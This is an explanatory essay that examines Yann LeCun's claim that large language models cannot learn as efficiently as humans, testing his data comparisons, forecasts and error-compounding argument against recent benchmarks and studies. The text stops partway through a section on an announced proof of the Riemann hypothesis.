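# Yann LeCun's view that large language models cannot reach human-level learning efficiency

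## What LeCun claims, and when he expects human-level AI

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers, and almost all current AI uses it. LeCun holds that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, will never learn as efficiently as people and animals do, however much data and computing power their makers add. He does expect other kinds of AI to overtake people. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

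LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that develops the alternative he favours and that had raised over $1 billion by April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). As its executive chairman, he has a financial interest in the case against LLMs. That interest bears on his warning of a bubble among the companies that build them, reported in Constantin (2026), *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*.

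### How an LLM learns

An LLM is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, about three bytes each. Given a run of tokens, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token in the text and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token more likely. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden or future parts of its data from the rest, so nobody has to label the data.

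LeCun does not object to self-supervised learning, which he promoted for years before LLMs existed. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he recalls that he had been working on prediction in video for at least ten years and was surprised that the method's great success came in language.

An LLM writes by picking one token, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. This process is called autoregressive because each token depends on all the tokens before it. After the initial training, developers usually train the network further on example answers from experts, people's ratings of its output or, for programs and proofs, the results of running or checking them.

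Learning efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who plays a game decently after an afternoon learns more efficiently than a program that needs ten million practice rounds, even if the program ends up playing better. LeCun cares about both skill and efficiency, but efficiency came first. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is still the basis of his research. Its abstract, as Bill Benzon quoted it on the forum LessWrong, opens with the question of how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals.

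### Three claims in one slogan

LeCun told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025), and he has repeated the line many times. It combines several claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily refute the others.

In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun says that we will never reach human-level AI "by just training on text". He supports this with an estimate that a four-year-old has already taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as many as the largest LLMs receive in training. This is a claim about data, so someone could accept it and conclude only that LLMs also need pictures, sound and video, which the large laboratories already give them.

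**Autoregressive generative models are not enough either, even with images and video.** This is the claim on which LeCun differs from his colleagues. He uses "generative model" to mean one that learns to predict or reconstruct data in full detail, down to the word or pixel. He told Manyika that many researchers had the instinct to "tokenize the world": cut video frames into small squares, turn each square into the same kind of list of numbers that represents a word, and train a giant model to predict the next few frames. He thinks this fails because video contains a lot of detail that the earlier frames don't determine. He also thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action, so that the machine can plan by comparing the outcomes of different actions.

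LeCun states the claim about method more strongly in some places than in others. He told Manyika that tokenized video "doesn't work that well". In *World Models*, the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) writes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" on continuous, noisy data. A single clear success would refute the stronger version, but the milder one is a matter of degree, so better video models would weaken it gradually.

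LeCun's claim is also hard to test because it is unclear what counts as an LLM. He told Manyika that a "pure" LLM does no search. In some systems, an LLM produces many candidate answers and a separate network scores them and picks the best. LeCun said these are no longer pure LLMs, though he called their kind of search very primitive. If such a system reached human level, his objection to scaling pure LLMs would still stand, but his advice that researchers who want human-level AI should avoid LLMs altogether would look bad. It seems fairer to read his claim as covering these systems too, since in his Brown slides he applies the same criticism to LLM-based agents, which use an LLM to carry out tasks with software tools.

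Gamble reports that LeCun does believe in language models for coding and mathematics. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that outside those two fields current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These are large exceptions. A machine that proves new theorems does more than replay knowledge, which LeCun concedes by exempting mathematics. So even spectacular success in mathematics or software does not contradict what he now says. But the exceptions narrow his claim to the physical world and to tasks where no program can check the answer.

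**LeCun nonetheless expects machines to surpass people.** He told Manyika there was "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, including science, but said "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still missing. He similarly wrote in *Human Level AI*, a May 2022 post, that scaling up is necessary but not sufficient. People who cite him as an authority for the view that human-level AI is impossible have misread him.

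### Intelligence as the ability to learn fast

LeCun bases these claims on a definition of intelligence. In his Brown slides, he defines it as the ability to handle unfamiliar tasks and problems with little or no training for them, rather than a collection of skills or a store of facts. His standard example is that any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, while machines that pass the bar exam cannot.

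The argument depends heavily on defining intelligence as quick adaptation. Under that definition, an LLM's exam results count for little, because the model may have needed enormous amounts of relevant training to achieve them. Someone who measures intelligence by what a system can do will see the same results as evidence that LLMs are approaching human level. LeCun and the LLM companies therefore disagree partly about what to measure, and benchmark scores can't resolve that part of the disagreement.

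"Minimal training" also needs a starting point. The ten-year-old who loads the dishwasher has already spent ten years handling objects, and an LLM that solves an unfamiliar puzzle from two examples in its prompt has already trained on trillions of tokens. Either one looks like a fast learner if training is measured from the start of the new task, but a slow one if it is measured from birth or the first training step. In the slides, LeCun does not specify which starting point he means.

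LeCun and three co-authors stated the idea more formally in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They propose that the field aim for a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills, because the list of skills to test is endless, while adaptation time is a single quantity that researchers can track.

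Adapting quickly is not quite the same as learning efficiently, though. A program that plays millions of simulated games overnight adapts quickly but uses a vast amount of practice. Goldfeder and colleagues treat self-play and large-scale simulation as legitimate ways to surpass human performance, while LeCun's slides from about five weeks later list the need for "massive simulation" among the failings of current AI. Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss efficiency under realistic resource limits, which reduces the conflict, but they never specify how much data a fast learner may use.

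### Why he rejects the word "general"

Most of the industry calls its goal artificial general intelligence, or AGI. "I hate that term", LeCun told an audience at Columbia University (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). He says people use it to mean human-level AI, and that calling this "general" assumes human intelligence is general. He thinks evolution gave people a specialised set of abilities that were useful for survival, and that we do not notice the gaps because we cannot easily imagine the problems these abilities don't cover. For example, a $30 gadget beats most people at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues ask whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is any good at chess. He is compared with other humans, but not compared with a program that isn't especially hard to write.

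LeCun prefers two other terms. "Advanced machine intelligence", which gives AMI Labs its name, means the kind of intelligence that animals and humans share, at any level. "Human-level AI" means a system with all human capabilities.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected publicly in December 2025. They argue that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody claims people have. In their view, the human brain is general in the weaker sense that, like a Turing machine (the idealised computer of mathematical theory), it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

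Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain matches a Turing machine even approximately. Even if it does, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis and the paper can both be right, because he is describing what a brain could learn without limits and the paper is about what it learns with them. The paper's position seems more useful for understanding learning efficiency, since efficiency only matters when time and data are limited. But its appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems is weaker than it looks. Those theorems show that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, and nearly all of those problems have no pattern. The world does have patterns, so a learner could be extremely broad in practice without contradicting the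 theorems. This dispute has little effect on the forecasts, because LeCun is willing to use the term "human-level AI" when he says when he expects it.

### What he has forecast, and when

LeCun at first gave no date for human-level AI. In his May 2022 post he reasoned that nobody can predict how long it will take to find the missing concepts, because nobody knows how many there are. After ChatGPT came out, he became more willing to estimate a number of years, mostly in reply to people who expected AGI soon. DailyAI's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun argues that AGI is far from imminent* (2023) contrasts his view with that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who had just predicted that AI would match people within five years. Digital Watch's *Human-level AI still a decade away, Meta scientist warns* covers his remarks of autumn 2024. The main source for 2025 is a Newsweek interview,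 reprinted in *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025), in which he discusses JEPA, his proposed replacement for generative models. The 2026 estimate comes from the question session after his lecture at Brown.

| Date | What he forecast | How long | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Human-level AI | No estimate | Discovery of an unknown number of new concepts |
| December 2023 | Human-level AI | "Clearly not in the next 5 years" | None stated |
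| 2024 (interview) | Human-level AI | At least a decade, "probably much more" | His own research plan succeeds |
| Autumn 2024 | Human-level AI | Many years, if not a decade | Working world models |
| April 2025 | A much better kind of AI for reasoning and planning | Three to five years | JEPA works |
| April 2025, repeated June 2026 | LLMs largely obsolete | Five years | A successor arrives (implied) |
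| April 2026 | Confidence of being on a good path, still short of human-level AI | Five years "at the very best" | A new approach built on world models |

"Five years" appears repeatedly in this table and means something different nearly every time. In 2023 it was a period in which human-level AI would not arrive, in 2025 it was the remaining useful life of LLMs, and in 2026 it was the soonest that researchers might feel sure of their direction. A headline with only the number can make LeCun look as if he had gone from pessimism to optimism and back.

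LeCun's estimates for human-level AI itself have hardly changed. In 2023 he ruled it out before the end of 2028, in 2026 before the spring of 2031, and in the longer of his 2024 estimates before 2034. These estimates are compatible. The only inconsistency is within 2024, when he gave a decade as the minimum in one interview and seemed to treat it as closer to the maximum in another, though he may just have been speaking loosely.

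His nearer forecasts have slipped a little. He told Newsweek that LLMs would be largely obsolete by 2030, then in June 2026 he again gave them five years, telling Bloomberg 2031. He first expected a better kind of AI between 2028 and 2030, but a year later he said that, at best, researchers might be *convinced* by 2031 that they were on the right path. These may not be quite the same milestone, and one year is a short record. Still, a forecast that stays five years away deserves less trust than one with a fixed date. His forecast of obsolescence also goes further than the rest of his position requires, since LLMs could fail to lead to human-level AI and still remain the best tool for writing software for decades.

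In his most recent remarks, he said in Seoul that AI will advance gradually, in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear overnight. At Brown he said to expect a long wait because, for 70 years, AI has always turned out to be harder than researchers thought.

Others expect it much sooner. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would replace the work of all software developers within one year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade. Amodei's software forecast could come true without contradicting LeCun, who already exempts coding, but Nobel-level work in biology or chemistry would be much harder to reconcile with his view. Hassabis is closer to LeCun than their argument over "general" suggests. He too doubts that models built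 exactly like today's will be enough, and he thinks the field may need one or two more breakthroughs, while LeCun says a few.

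## The comparison between a child and an LLM

LeCun's best-known argument that LLMs are missing something is a comparison of the number of bytes a four-year-old has seen with the number an LLM has read. He has used different numbers at different times, so it matters which version someone is quoting. On 30 November 2026, the Chinese news site DoNews reported one version as coming from a recent interview, based on a clip shared on X, but the same words appear in a transcript from May 2025. His fullest recent version is in the slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown.

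### The arithmetic, old and new

In those slides, LeCun assumes that a typical LLM trains on 3 × 10^13 tokens, or about 2 × 10^13 words. At three bytes per token, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. Someone who read 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would read about 49 million words a year and need roughly 400,000 years to read the whole training set.

LeCun assumes that a child is awake for 16,000 hours (5.8 × 10^7 seconds) in the first four years, or about 11 hours a day. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, and he estimates that each carries about one byte a second. At two megabytes a second, the child receives about 1.1 × 10^14 bytes over that time, roughly a quarter more than the LLM.

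An earlier version of the comparison estimated that the child had received 50 times as much data as the LLM. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces this version with the LLM's total given as 10^13 bytes. But 10^13 tokens at two bytes each come to 2 × 10^13 bytes, the total that yields a factor of about 50.

| Assumption | Earlier version | April 2026 | Effect on the child's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
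| Tokens the LLM reads | 1 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 | Divides it by 3 |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 | Divides it by 1.5 |
| Bytes per second in each nerve fibre | 10 | 1 | Divides it by 10 |
| LLM's total | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 0.9 × 10^14 bytes | |
| Child's total | About 10^15 bytes | 1.1 × 10^14 bytes | |
| Child's lead | About 50 times | About 1.2 times | Divides it by 45 |

The growth of training sets explains only a factor of three of the change. Most of it comes from the figure for the nerve fibres, which has nothing to do with LLMs and for which LeCun gives no source in the slides. If one input can change by a factor of ten, a lead of a quarter is too small to be meaningful, so the slide's conclusion that the child "has seen more data" is too strong. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he made the safer claim at the RAISE Summit in Paris in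 2026 that the two amounts are about equal.

### What equal bytes would mean

The arithmetic somewhat supports LeCun's claim about text. If a child and an LLM take in the same number of bytes, but only the child comes to understand how objects behave, then text is probably a poor source of that kind of knowledge.

Measured in bytes, the child and the LLM have used about the same amount of data, and in the earlier version of the comparison the child used 50 times more. The comparison therefore does not show that the child learns more from each byte, and people who cite it as proof that LLMs waste data misread it.

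Bytes are also a bad measure of information. An hour of staring at a nursery wall is 7.2 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, and nearly all of it is redundant. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but replies, in the version that Le copied, that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. A model can only learn to fill in a hidden part of its data if the rest contains clues to it, so it can learn nothing from random noise, which has no redundancy. This is correct, but it weakens his calculation. If learning depends on structure, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there was to learn.

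Blind children are a harder problem for the argument, because they get no useful information through the optic nerves yet learn to talk, reason and find their way around. So 10^14 bytes of visual data can't be a requirement for human intelligence. This doesn't show that training on text alone is enough, since blind children also hear, touch things, move about and get responses from other people. But it suggests that acting in the world matters more than the bandwidth of the eyes, a claim that needs a different argument from LeCun's calculation.

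The calculation also leaves out the images and video that the large laboratories now use to train their models. The Next Web reports that LeCun responded to this point at the RAISE Summit by saying that such models still miss most of how the physical world works, because they convert pictures into tokens and process them alongside words. This objection is to the method and doesn't depend on the byte count.

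### Words heard and hours at the wheel

The case that people learn more efficiently rests on two other comparisons, and both are stronger than the byte count.

One way to compare a child with an LLM is to count words. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, calculates a deliberately high upper limit of about 105 million words heard by age four, assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day. The essay puts the real number 10 to 100 times lower. LeCun's typical LLM is trained on about 190,000 times as many words as the upper limit, and millions of times as many as the more realistic estimates.

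That gap is huge, but the two learners end up with different skills. From its extra words, an LLM also learns chemistry, contract law and several programming languages, which a four-year-old doesn't know. A fairer comparison would count the words a model needs to reach a child's command of language, and researchers have tested this directly with small models.

LeCun also points out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and asks why there are still no Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere with no human help. One objection is that the teenager has been preparing for at least sixteen years. At LeCun's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, that is 64,000 hours of watching things move, and 20 hours of practice adds about 0.03% to that.

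LeCun would not dispute this, since he thinks people learn fast because they already have a mental model of the world. But, as with the ten-year-old at the dishwasher, if we don't count a person's earlier learning as part of learning the new task, we shouldn't count an LLM's initial training either. The driving example then shows that a human childhood prepares a learner for driving better than anything engineers have yet given a car, but not which kind of preparation is better for other new tasks.

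Evolution complicates both comparisons, because a newborn's brain already reflects hundreds of millions of years of selection. *AI Learning Efficiency* replies that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, while a small LLM, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up about 12 gigabytes. Genes also don't vary with the language a child will speak. So people probably inherit a way of learning rather than a store of facts. That seems right, but it only answers part of the objection. A very good way of learning might fit into 700 megabytes, and evolution may have needed an enormous number of lives to find it, which neither comparison counts as part of what the child needed.

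### Why LeCun thinks children learn better

LeCun accepts the point about evolution in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026), written with the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik. They write that no animal starts from a randomly initialised network, and that inherited structure guides what an animal learns and how quickly. The paper also states the efficiency argument better than the byte count does, because it offers a reason for the difference.

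Children learn more efficiently than LLMs because they control their own learning. Dupoux and colleagues distinguish learning by observation, which they call System A, from learning by action, System B. Infants do both from birth. Between six and nine months, they specialise in human faces and lose the ability to tell monkey faces apart, which takes only observation. They learn to walk, however, by trying and falling over. A third component, System M, controls what they attend to and when they switch between watching, trying, asking and daydreaming. For example, infants look longest at sequences that are neither too simple nor too complex, and so set their own curriculum.

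For an LLM, engineers do the work of System M by choosing the data and fixing the order of the training phases in advance. After release, according to the paper, the model learns "essentially *nothing*", and if the world changes, experts have to build a new model.

This also explains why a byte count is misleading. A child chooses where to look, so its 10^14 bytes are not a random sample of the world. Two learners could receive the same amount of data and learn very different amounts if only one of them chose what to look at.

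As a remedy, the paper proposes having a computer imitate evolution by running millions of simulated lives and adjusting the starting design until the learners it produces do well. Each learner might then be efficient, but the search for it would use far more experience than any child gets. The paper also says fully autonomous, broad learning systems are "probably decades away", which is more pessimistic than most of what LeCun says about timing in interviews.

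The main evidence against the claim that deployed models learn nothing is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt. If a user invents a code and shows an LLM a few decoded messages, the LLM can often decode the next one. The network's stored numbers don't change, but the examples are part of the text from which it predicts, so they alter what it computes. Dupoux and colleagues are right that this doesn't permanently change the model, but very few examples can change its behaviour.

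The paper mentions prompting as the way users adapt a finished model, and describes newer techniques for adapting models while they run as "minor variations over an overall rigid system". It contrasts these models with children, who learn a whole language in what an engineer would call deployment. How minor the variations are is an empirical question, and the paper suggests two suitable tests: how many tries a machine needs to learn a new video game, and how much exposure it needs to acquire a language as well as a child does. Researchers now run tests much like both.

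### Language from a child's share of words

BabyLM is a yearly contest, begun in 2023, to train the best language model on roughly the number of words a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit of 10 million words for the smaller standard track and 100 million for the larger. A model in the smaller track may train on the same words repeatedly, up to a total of 100 million words including repeats.

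Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, recorded the public leaderboard for that track on 8 September 2026. Their own two models held the top places, and an autonomous AI research system had developed both. They compared these two with the eight best entries from other teams:

| What the test asks | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two sentences is grammatical? | 67 to 73% | 50% |
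| Where is an object after several moves? | 17 to 29% | Not given |
| Which everyday physical action makes sense? | 36 to 41% | 37.5% |

A small model trained on ten million words therefore learns a fair amount of grammar and almost no physical common sense, as LeCun would expect. But the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because a child who has heard ten million words has also seen and handled many of the things the words refer to. A near-chance score on physical common sense after ten million words also doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from ten trillion words of text.

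According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 BabyLM winner among language-task entries in the smaller track learned by filling in masked words, and changed which words it masked as training went on. Other strong entries combined masking with next-token prediction. So predicting only the next token is probably not the most efficient way to use scarce text, as LeCun suspects. But these systems still predict words, which makes them generative models in his sense, and they are much closer to an LLM than to what he proposes.

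### Vision from a child's share of video

Other researchers have tested what a model can learn from recordings of the world as an infant sees it. The largest collection of such recordings, BabyView, comes from cameras that young children wore on their heads. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) notes that earlier models learned to connect words with objects from this kind of footage, though it is unclear how robust that learning was.

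In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. The network receives one full video frame and a tenth of another from up to half a second later, and predicts the remaining pixels. It gets no labels or text. To locate an object with it, the researchers shift one small patch of the image and check which other pixels the network predicts will move with the patch.

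The network did well on basic perception. It identified which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, ahead of older vision-language models such as GPT-4o. It picked out objects about as well as some networks trained on large labelled photo collections, but not as well as the best of them. On short clips of a hand pushing, lifting or supporting things, it scored close to 100% in almost every category. A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child, less than 1% of the waking time in LeCun's calculation, performed similarly on most tasks.

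This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot about objects and motion from a small amount of ordinary visual experience, without language. It fits less well with another part of his view, because the network predicts pixels, an approach he has told researchers to abandon. Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2, a model built on LeCun's own method, on the same children's video, and it did worse. They caution that V-JEPA 2 has no built-in way to perform these tasks without extra training, so its low scores may partly reflect the tests they devised for it. This caveat is fair for most of the results but less convincing for the clips of hands and objects. The standard V-JEPA 2, which had seen far more video, also came close to 100% on those clips, so the problem there seems to be the shortage of data.

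The tasks are still much simpler than clearing a dinner table. They cover fractions of a second, and the test with hands and objects leaves out object permanence, the knowledge that things exist even when out of sight. Aw and colleagues also compared their network mainly with other networks, because few benchmarks allow a direct comparison with people.

### Unfamiliar games

Since LeCun's Brown lecture, results have changed most on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. Each game is played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured squares. Players are not told the rules or the goal, so they have to work out what the squares represent, what their actions do and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

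The score measures learning efficiency by comparing the number of actions an AI takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an AI that takes twice as many as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. This keeps a system from reaching a high score by trying everything. Later levels also count for more.

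| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March and July figures are from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, the software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*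 (OpenAI, 2026) describes how much these two changes helped GPT-5.6.

ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This counts as intelligent behaviour under LeCun's definition of intelligence as quick adaptation. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used both to plan. That is a world model in almost exactly LeCun's sense. In April, LeCun wrote that agents based on LLMs have "no way to imagine the effect of actions", which is no longer true for games like these.

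LeCun still has good replies. The games are small, exact and free of noise, and a player can describe them completely in symbols. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what had happened so far. The benchmark may therefore mostly reward coding, which LeCun already exempts from his argument. The score also doesn't count the trillions of tokens a model was trained on or how much it reasons between moves. The official tests use games that developers haven't seen, but companies may have trained their models on similar ones.

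The gap between the two setups fits the diagnosis of Dupoux and colleagues quite well. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when the software doesn't preserve its reasoning, because nothing it works out about a game changes the network. A person who learns a game on Monday still has some of the skill on Friday without keeping a transcript. But "essentially nothing" understates what the system can do, since it can work out an unknown game in fewer moves than most people, even if it has forgotten the game by the next session.

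## Why LeCun thinks next-token prediction falls short

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) gave two reasons why scaling language models is not enough: next-token prediction fits text much better than video, and the models can reason only in very limited ways. The ARC-AGI-3 games, unlike video, come as exact grids of symbols, which suit a model that reads and writes tokens. LeCun has also argued that the models' errors accumulate as they write, and that text leaves out most of common sense.

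### Video and the car at the fork

An LLM can handle uncertainty about the next word by assigning a probability to every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says this is easy because the number of words is finite, while a probability distribution over all possible video frames is "mathematically intractable". Even a 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has 256^10,000 possibilities. That number has about 24,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each possible image.

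A simpler method is to have the network output one predicted frame and penalise it for the squared difference between each predicted pixel and the real one. The problem shows up in a scene from LeCun's 2022 paper, where a car approaches a fork in the road. Suppose the car turns left half the time. A pixel on the left-hand road will be black (0) if the car goes left and pale grey (200) if it goes right. If the network predicts the value p for that pixel, its average squared error is ½p² + ½(200 − p)². Predicting 0 or 200 gives an error of 20,000, while predicting 100 gives the minimum, 10,000. The same happens on the right-hand road, so training rewards the network for drawing a half-transparent car on each road, which never happens in reality.

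LeCun proposes avoiding blurry predictions by discarding unpredictable detail before predicting anything. At least two other methods avoid the blur while still predicting pixels.

One way to predict video is to copy how LLMs generate text. A 1,000-token answer has about 10^5,000 possible versions, far too many to list, so an LLM chooses one token at a time. A video model can similarly choose one small patch of the frame at a time, based on the patches before it. For example, once it has drawn a car's bonnet on the left-hand road, it will put the rest of the car there too. Multiplying the patch probabilities gives a probability for the whole frame, so it is too strong to call video prediction intractable.

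The other is diffusion. During training, a program adds noise to real pictures and the network learns to remove some of it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. The car's position is vague at first, but the random starting noise soon pushes it to one side, and later steps sharpen that turn. Today's video generators use methods like these and produce sharp output.

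The blur is therefore a problem with one way of training, so LeCun needs a different argument against generative models as a whole. He argues that they waste computation. In the 2022 paper, he notes that nobody can predict the texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond for long without "enormous resources". That seems right, but it makes the dispute about how many resources prediction takes.

Sharp video is also weak evidence of understanding. It shows that the model has produced one definite outcome, but that outcome may be impossible, such as a crisp car driving through a wall. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues gave video generators the start of real filmed events and compared the continuations with what actually happened. The models did poorly on physics, and the ones with more realistic-looking output were no better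 at it. Those models are now nearly two years old. However, the network that Aw and colleagues trained on children's video learned a good deal about objects by predicting pixels, so this kind of training can produce physical knowledge, though it doesn't guarantee it.

LeCun goes further in public. At the RAISE Summit, he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. That claim is hard to defend now that people routinely use these models to read photographs and charts, though raw sensor data is harder for them to handle.

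### Do errors compound?

LeCun's most mathematical argument comes from lecture slides he began showing in 2023. He assumes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer.

| Chance of error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
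|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With an error rate of 1% per token, about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be correct, and half of all answers would contain an error by the 69th token. LeCun concluded that autoregressive models are doomed unless someone redesigns them.

LeCun's algebra is correct, but his assumptions aren't. Many texts can answer the same question, so an unusual word is rarely an error. His definition allows for this, since e is the chance that a token leaves the set of correct answers. But that set also includes answers in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. By this definition, a token is an error only if the model can't recover from it, and such tokens are much rarer than ordinary mistakes. Errors are also not independent. In a proof or program, the preceding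 tokens nearly determine most of the next ones, and the risk is concentrated in a few decisions.

The exponential decline disappears if the formula allows for recovery. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token, but once it is off track, each further token has a probability of 0.1 of bringing it back. In the long run, it is on track 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) of the time, or about 91%.

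The best evidence that models recover from mistakes is the length of the tasks they now finish. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human up to 27 hours. These are mostly software tasks with checkable answers. If such a task took a million tokens (an illustrative figure), then by LeCun's formula a model would need a per-token error rate below one in a million to succeed half the time. It is much more plausible that the models make many mistakes and fix most of them.

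Errors may well still compound over long projects, but much more slowly than LeCun's formula suggests. If a model fails at a constant rate per hour of work, a 50% success rate on 27-hour tasks means a failure rate of about 2.5% an hour, and the model would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of up to about four hours. In March 2025, METR put the task length for 50% success at about an hour, so the failure rate has also fallen quickly, although the newer tasks are harder and the comparison is rough. LeCun's argument is strongest when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a robot drops a glass or an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

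### Answering without searching

A standard LLM does the same amount of computation for each token, whether the token completes a greeting or a key step in a proof. LeCun thinks this is the wrong way to solve a new problem. He told Manyika that an intelligent machine needs one component to search for solutions and another to check whether they are good. In his view, a pure LLM has neither, and systems that generate and rate many answers have only crude versions of both.

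LeCun objects partly to searching for answers among sequences of tokens. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, so a program can try only a tiny fraction. Chess programs manage by scoring moves and exploring only the promising ones. LeCun would rather search among continuous representations. If a small change in an action causes a small change in the predicted result, a computer can calculate which change would help without trying them all. In his 2022 paper, he acknowledges that this may fail where choices are abrupt, as they often are in high-level decisions, and that a planner might then need the kind of trial-and-error search that chess programs use.

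LLMs have also changed since 2022, and developers now train them with reinforcement learning on written reasoning. The model writes a long attempt at a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. The model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more, and it can use what it has written as working memory. Training also reinforces checking steps and abandoning approaches that fail, because those habits lead to correct answers more often.

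The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published a clear early demonstration in January 2025. Its *DeepSeek-R1* paper describes a model that received only this kind of reinforcement learning after its initial training. The model's score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. As it improved, its answers got longer and it began rechecking its own work.

This is search, in the sense that the model tries several routes and rejects some. It still happens in tokens, so LeCun can fairly call it inefficient. But he also wrote in the 2022 paper that specifying a goal for such models on the fly is "essentially impossible", and people now do it every day by typing the goal into a prompt.

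### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

One test of this argument is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how closely the count of prime numbers follows a smooth prediction. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had done so with Claude. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on the code and confirmed the next day that it was valid.

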